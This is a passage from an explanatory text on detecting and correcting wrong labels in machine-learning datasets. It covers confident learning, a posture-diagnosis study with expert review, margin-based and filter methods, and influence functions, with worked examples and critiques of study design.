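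In a second experiment, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues took a network trained on CIFAR-10 and gave each of 100 training images the small change that would have flipped its predicted label. They kept the correct labels and continued training. The boundary moved much further away from these 100 images in the direction of the change, but far less around 1,000 images they had not altered. Accuracy on the test images stayed at 90%.

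These experiments changed the images, not the labels, so they are only indirect evidence about wrong labels. They suggest that correcting 100 labels could reshape the boundary around those examples without visibly changing accuracy. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues point out that the training examples that hold a network's boundary in place need not be the closest to it. Someone who corrects labels by looking near the boundary should therefore retrain the network and measure the margins again after each round, because different examples may then be closest to the boundary.

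## Posture measurements: finding wrong labels and checking them with experts

Medical labels are harder to correct than the label on a neat 3 marked as a 5, because they often record one examiner's judgement and a second examiner might disagree. Dindorf, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) studied such labels for back shape in *Machine Learning and Explainable Artificial Intelligence Using Counterfactual Explanations*. They used software to flag suspect labels and asked experts to judge the flagged cases again. They also computed counterfactuals to see which changes in the measurements would change a diagnosis.

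### Two classifiers for the shape of the back

The study covered 1,149 people and two conditions: hyperkyphosis (a hunched upper back) and hyperlordosis (a hollow lower back). An examiner put white markers along each person's spine, and a scanner recorded their positions four times. The researchers averaged the scans and calculated three measurements, each as a percentage of trunk height:

| Measurement | Meaning |
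|---|---|
| FC | Horizontal distance between the curve of the neck and the curve of the upper back |
| FL | Horizontal distance between the curve of the lower back and the curve of the upper back |
| KI | A combination of the two, printed as (FC − FL)/2 |

Four experts shared the labelling, but each person was examined by only one of them. The experts diagnosed a hunched back in 420 people and a hollow back in 411.

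There was good reason to doubt some of these labels. Dindorf and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which 28 clinicians judged posture from photographs. Their agreement had a kappa of only 0.16, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. At that kappa, two examiners who each diagnosed a hunched back in 37% of people would disagree about roughly four people in ten.

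For each condition, the researchers trained a Gaussian process classifier on age, gender and the three measurements. This kind of classifier is built to give similar scores to people with similar measurements. It averages over many smooth functions compatible with the training labels and turns the result into a probability, which tends to stay near 1/2 where the labels conflict or the data are sparse.

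### Confident learning on five people

The software that flagged the labels uses confident learning, a method that Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, developed for finding wrong labels without any labels known to be right. In its basic form it works as follows:

1. Divide the data into parts. Train the classifier on all but one part, use it to predict the part left out, and repeat until every example has a prediction from a model that never saw its label.
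2. For each class, average the predicted probability of that class over the examples that carry its label. This average is the threshold for the class.
3. Assign each example to a class whose probability reaches that class's threshold. If several do, choose the most probable one. If none does, leave the example out of the count.
4. Flag every example whose assigned class differs from its label.

The first step matters because a model that has fitted a wrong label agrees with it. Five invented people show how the rest works.

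| Person | Label | Probability of hunched | Probability of normal | Assigned class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | hunched | 0.95 | 0.05 | hunched |
| B | hunched | 0.90 | 0.10 | hunched |
| C | hunched | 0.10 | 0.90 | normal (flagged) |
| D | normal | 0.60 | 0.40 | none |
| E | normal | 0.05 | 0.95 | normal |

The threshold for "hunched" is the average of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.10, which is 0.65. The threshold for "normal" is the average of 0.40 and 0.95, which is 0.675. C's probability of being normal is well above 0.675, so the method flags C's label. The model also predicts a different label for D, but D reaches neither threshold, so the method doesn't count it.

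The method then estimates the error rate by scaling the counts up to the number of labels in each class. Of the three "hunched" labels, it counted two as right and one as wrong. Of the two "normal" labels, it counted only E's, which was right, so it treats both as right. The estimate is one wrong label in five, but the true number is two if D's label is also wrong.

Separate thresholds help when a model is more confident about one class than another. Dindorf and colleagues added synthetic examples of the rarer class to balance their training data, which tends to raise the predicted probability of that class. The threshold for that class rises too, so the flags change less than with a fixed cutoff. The probabilities still have to be reasonably good. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) argues that the search for wrong labels depends crucially on the choice of model.

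Northcutt and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, their method finds all the wrong labels and no others. One assumption is that the chance of an error depends only on the true class, not on the individual example. This is unlikely to hold for posture labels, because examiners often disagree about people whose posture falls between a mild weakness and a condition that needs treatment.

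A flag can also indicate that two classes overlap. MIT's course page *Label Errors and Confident Learning* gives the example of "bathtub" and "tub" in ImageNet.

### What the experts changed

Two experts judged each flagged person again through a digital survey, without seeing the original label. If they disagreed, a third expert judged the case and the majority decided.

| | Hunched back | Hollow back |
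|---|---|---|
| Labels flagged | 130 (11.3%) | 110 (9.6%) |
| First two experts agreed | 94 | 89 |
| Third expert needed | 36 | 21 |
| Labels changed | 112 | 98 |
| F1 score with original test labels | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| F1 score with corrected test labels | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Area under precision–recall curve, original labels | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Area under precision–recall curve, corrected labels | 0.97 | 0.97 |

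The precision–recall curve plots the share of positive predictions that are right against the share of true cases found, at every cutoff. The area under this curve is 1 for a perfect classifier and would be about 0.37 here for random guessing.

The experts changed 86% of the flagged hunched-back labels and 89% of the flagged hollow-back labels. Dindorf and colleagues conclude that around 10% of the test labels were wrong and that the original labels had made the classifiers look worse than they were.

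Part of the improvement was guaranteed, however. With two classes, a flagged label nearly always contradicts the model's prediction, so changing the label turns an apparent error into a correct answer. Because the experts rechecked only flagged labels, their changes could almost never lower the model's measured accuracy. If they had tossed a coin for each of the 130 flagged labels for a hunched back, they would have changed about 65 labels and raised accuracy by 5.7 percentage points. The 112 changes they actually made raised it by about 9.7 points.

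The experts still agreed with the classifier much more often than expected by chance. Even if any two examiners disagree about four people in ten, a change rate of 86% is far higher than second opinions on random cases would produce. But the original examiners had also looked at the person, while the survey showed the experts the recorded data with age and gender. The experts may have agreed with the classifier partly because they saw much the same information as it did.

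A better design would mix the flagged cases with randomly chosen unflagged ones and not tell the experts which were which. The share of unflagged labels they changed would show how often the experts overturn any label and help estimate how many errors the software missed. Few medical projects would have the resources to review every label, as Larson and Leach (2026) did in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*. They checked a whole collection of 400,000 scanned documents against written criteria for each class and found that about 10.5% of the labels were wrong, with rates from 1.5% for résumés to 31.3% for letters.

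Dindorf and colleagues also applied confident learning to the training data, but this did not improve the classifiers, perhaps because the errors had done little harm. The number of people labelled as having a hunched back rose only from 420 to 424, so 58 of the 112 changes added this label and 54 removed it. Errors that nearly balance move the best boundary only slightly, and a smooth model with five inputs can average many of them out.

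### Counterfactuals with impossible measurements

The researchers generated ten counterfactuals for each person with a program that searches for several different edits at once. It could change the three posture measurements but not age or gender. To make people with a hollow back count as healthy, it changed FL most, then KI. For people with a hunched back, it changed FC most, then KI, and FL only slightly.

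These are the measurements that differ between healthy people and people with each condition, so the edits make medical sense. The edited values also resembled those of healthy people, except for a small difference in FL for a hunched back. This is weak support because the program had only three measurements to choose from, and the researchers left out everyone the model had misclassified. They also took the median of each person's ten edits, which can hide combinations that make no sense.

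KI is calculated from FC and FL, so some combinations of the three values are impossible. In one published example of a hollow back, most edits lowered KI and FL but left FC unchanged. Under the printed formula, however, lowering FL alone raises KI. For example, if FC is 12 and FL falls from 8 to 6, KI rises from 2 to 3. The minus sign in the formula may be a misprint for a plus, in which case KI would fall from 10 to 9. Even then, such an edit would be possible only if KI fell by exactly half as much as FL, and Dindorf and colleagues describe no rule that enforces this. Letting the program edit only FC and FL, and recalculating KI each time, would prevent impossible combinations.

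A simpler model might have made the counterfactuals unnecessary. Logistic regression, which has a straight decision boundary, did as well for a hollow back and almost as well for a hunched back (0.95 versus 0.97). Its weights show directly how each measurement affects the score, and Dindorf and colleagues suggest using it where an explanation matters.

### Close calls or confident disagreements?

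Wrong labels often lie near a boundary, so one could also look for them by checking the examples with the smallest margins. If only the model's probabilities are available, the gap between the two highest can substitute for the margin. Among the five invented people, D has the smallest gap (0.2), so one would check D first and C, whose gap is 0.8, later. Confident learning instead flags C but not D.

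In the previous section's invented dataset, 25 of the 34 wrong labels were on the 100 ambiguous images and the other nine were on the 900 clear ones. Suppose the small-margin rule selects exactly the ambiguous images and confident disagreement selects exactly the nine mislabeled clear images.

| Search rule | Images to check | Wrong labels found | Correct labels checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small margin | 100 | 25 | 75 |
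| Confident disagreement | 9 | 9 | 0 |

Checking only the images where the classifier confidently disagrees with the label wastes less of the experts' time but misses most of the errors. The small-margin rule finds more errors, but three of every four images it selects are hard and correctly labelled. A second opinion from one expert may not be enough to decide the label of a hard image, so each one needs several experts.

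Real searches don't separate the two groups so neatly. The first two posture experts disagreed about 28% of the cases flagged for a hunched back, so the software was confident about many people whom experts found ambiguous. On CIFAR-10, *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) also found a mismatch between the errors that people recognise and those that confident learning reports. A collection of "hard" images can also contain many wrong labels. ImageNet-Hard is a test made of images that a model had failed on. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) found that 32.4% of the images in the half from ImageNet had no correct answer among their accepted labels. Correcting the labels raised the best model's score on that half from 62.5% to 70.5%.

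Bäuerle, Neumann and Ropinski (2018), in *Classifier-Guided Visual Correction of Noisy Labels for Image Classification Tasks*, avoid a strict cutoff by ranking the disagreements. Their score for an example is

$$\frac{\max_j p_j + (1 - p_{\text{label}})}{2},$$

where $p_j$ is the probability of class $j$ and $p_{\text{label}}$ is the probability of the example's own label. C scores 0.90 and D scores 0.60. The other three score 0.50, as does every example whose label the model agrees with. A person works down the list and decides each case, so D gets checked if there is time. With a classifier that agrees with 92% of the labels, the list contains at most 8% of the data. Bäuerle and colleagues used this approach to find a frog labelled "cat" in CIFAR-10 and a 3 labelled 5 in MNIST. But a wrong label that the classifier agrees with never gets onto the list.

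*Hard Samples, Bad Labels* (2025) describes another approach, which tracks the margin during training. The margin is the score for the given label minus the highest score for any other class, so it is negative when the model favors another class. A mislabeled example tends to have a low total margin over all of training, because similar examples with correct labels keep pushing the model away from the wrong label. The total includes the margins from before the model fits the wrong label.

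Classifiers were used to find wrong labels long before confident learning. Brodley and Friedl (1999) turned the idea into a general method in *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data*, though they credit a 1972 study with using one simple classifier to clean the data for another. They trained three kinds of classifier on part of the data and used them to predict the labels of the rest. One version of their filter discarded an example if at least two classifiers predicted a different label from the one given, and a stricter version discarded it only if all three did.

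To test the filters, Brodley and Friedl changed labels between classes that experts tend to confuse, such as grassland and wooded grassland in satellite data. These are the results for the satellite data when each label in those classes had a 10% chance of being changed:

| Filter | Correct labels discarded | Wrong labels kept |
|---|---|---|
| At least two of three disagree | 17% | 9% |
| All three disagree | 6% | 25% |

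Like confident disagreement, the stricter filter spares more correct labels but misses more wrong ones. When the chance of a change was 20%, the two-out-of-three filter raised the accuracy of a nearest-neighbour classifier from 76.5% to 85.0%, close to the 87.3% the classifier reached without added errors. Brodley and Friedl warn that a filter can discard correctly labelled exceptions to a general rule. Sending the flagged cases to experts, as in the posture study, reduces that risk.

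### Do local explanations reveal a wrong label?

An expert who checks a flagged label might want to see why the model disagrees with it. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) tested whether local explanations help with this. They flipped 10% of the training labels and trained a network to tell birds from dogs. For each mislabelled image, they compared the explanation from this network with the explanation from one trained on the correct label.

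The two explanations looked much the same. Their structural similarity, a measure of visual likeness that is 1 for identical images, ranged from 0.73 to 0.99 across all the methods tested, including LIME and SHAP. Someone looking at a single heat map would be unlikely to notice the wrong label.

One reason may be that, as with the ECGs, a heat map doesn't show the direction of an effect. If a picture of a dog is labeled "bird", the network may still use the dog's head to arrive at "bird". The network may also not have learned all the wrong labels. It matched 93.2% of its training labels, so it could have failed to learn up to two thirds of the flipped ones. In those cases both networks would classify the animal as a dog, and their explanations should look alike. A fairer test would compare only images whose wrong label the network had learned.

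Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people to decide whether a dog-breed classifier was ready for sale. They saw its predictions and explanations, and rejected the model trained on wrong labels, with median ratings of 1 or 2 out of 5. But they overwhelmingly cited its wrong predictions as their reason, not the explanations. The same explanation methods revealed a planted shortcut, in which every bird had a sky background and every dog a bamboo forest. Local explanations are therefore better suited to finding a misleading feature than a wrong label.

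### Tracing an error to its training examples

Influence functions explain an error by pointing to training examples instead of input features. They estimate how the loss on a test example $k$ (the penalty for its prediction) would change if training example $j$ counted slightly more:

$$I(j,k) = -\,\nabla L_k^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L_j.$$

The gradients $\nabla L_k$ and $\nabla L_j$ measure how fast each example's loss changes with the model's parameters, and $H$ describes the curvature of the average training loss. A positive value means that the training example makes the test prediction worse.

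Suppose a model has one parameter, with $H = 2$, $\nabla L_j = 4$ and $\nabla L_k = -3$. Lowering the parameter reduces the loss on $j$, but raising it reduces the loss on $k$. The gradients have opposite signs, so the influence, $-(-3)(4)/2 = 6$, is positive. A mislabelled 9 can conflict with correctly labelled test 9s in this way.

Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026), in *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions*, tested this on MNIST's 4s and 9s. They relabelled 20% of the training 9s as 4s, trained a small network, and averaged each training image's influence over all the test images that the network misclassified. At a threshold of 0.5, they found almost 90% of the changed labels (about 1,070) and flagged only 0.40% of the correct ones (about 42). However, someone who didn't already know which labels were wrong would not know where to set the threshold.

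Wrong labels were much harder to find in chest X-rays. Jørgensen and colleagues trained a larger network to detect fluid around the lungs after changing 20% of the positive labels to negative. The changed labels tended to have higher influence scores, but many correct labels had high scores too. For one misclassified X-ray, only three of the ten most harmful training images had changed labels, compared with all ten in the digit example. The researchers call this significant because it exceeds the 20% expected by chance, but if 20% of the training labels had been wrong, ten randomly chosen images would include at least three wrong labels about a third of the time. The actual share was lower because the researchers changed only positive labels. This makes the result somewhat stronger, but it comes from a single X-ray.

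One possible cause is that the influence was calculated from only the last layer of the larger network, to save computing time. The method also needs test images with reliable labels, because a wrong test label would make correct training examples look harmful. The test labels in the posture study were in doubt.

Influence scores may also become less useful once a network has fitted its wrong labels, because the gradients of those examples shrink. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) measured this for self-influence, an example's influence on its own loss, in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*. On CIFAR-10 with human labels, of which 40% were wrong, self-influence ranked a wrong label above a correct one only about three quarters of the time.

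Li and colleagues therefore ignore the size of an example's gradient and use its pattern, meaning which parameters it would change most. They compare this pattern with the average pattern of each class, switch the label to the closest other class, and flag the example if the new label fits better. For a cat labelled "dog", the label "cat" would usually fit better. In a preliminary version of their paper, the method found 61% to 72% of the wrong labels in that dataset, depending on the network, and 97% to 98% of its flags were right. Confident learning ranked the labels about as well, but a smaller share of its flags were right, and it took about 100 times as much computation because it trained four more networks. Across the datasets with known answers, the replacement that Li and colleagues' method proposed for a wrong label was correct in 39% to 93% of cases, so a person still needs to choose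 the correction.
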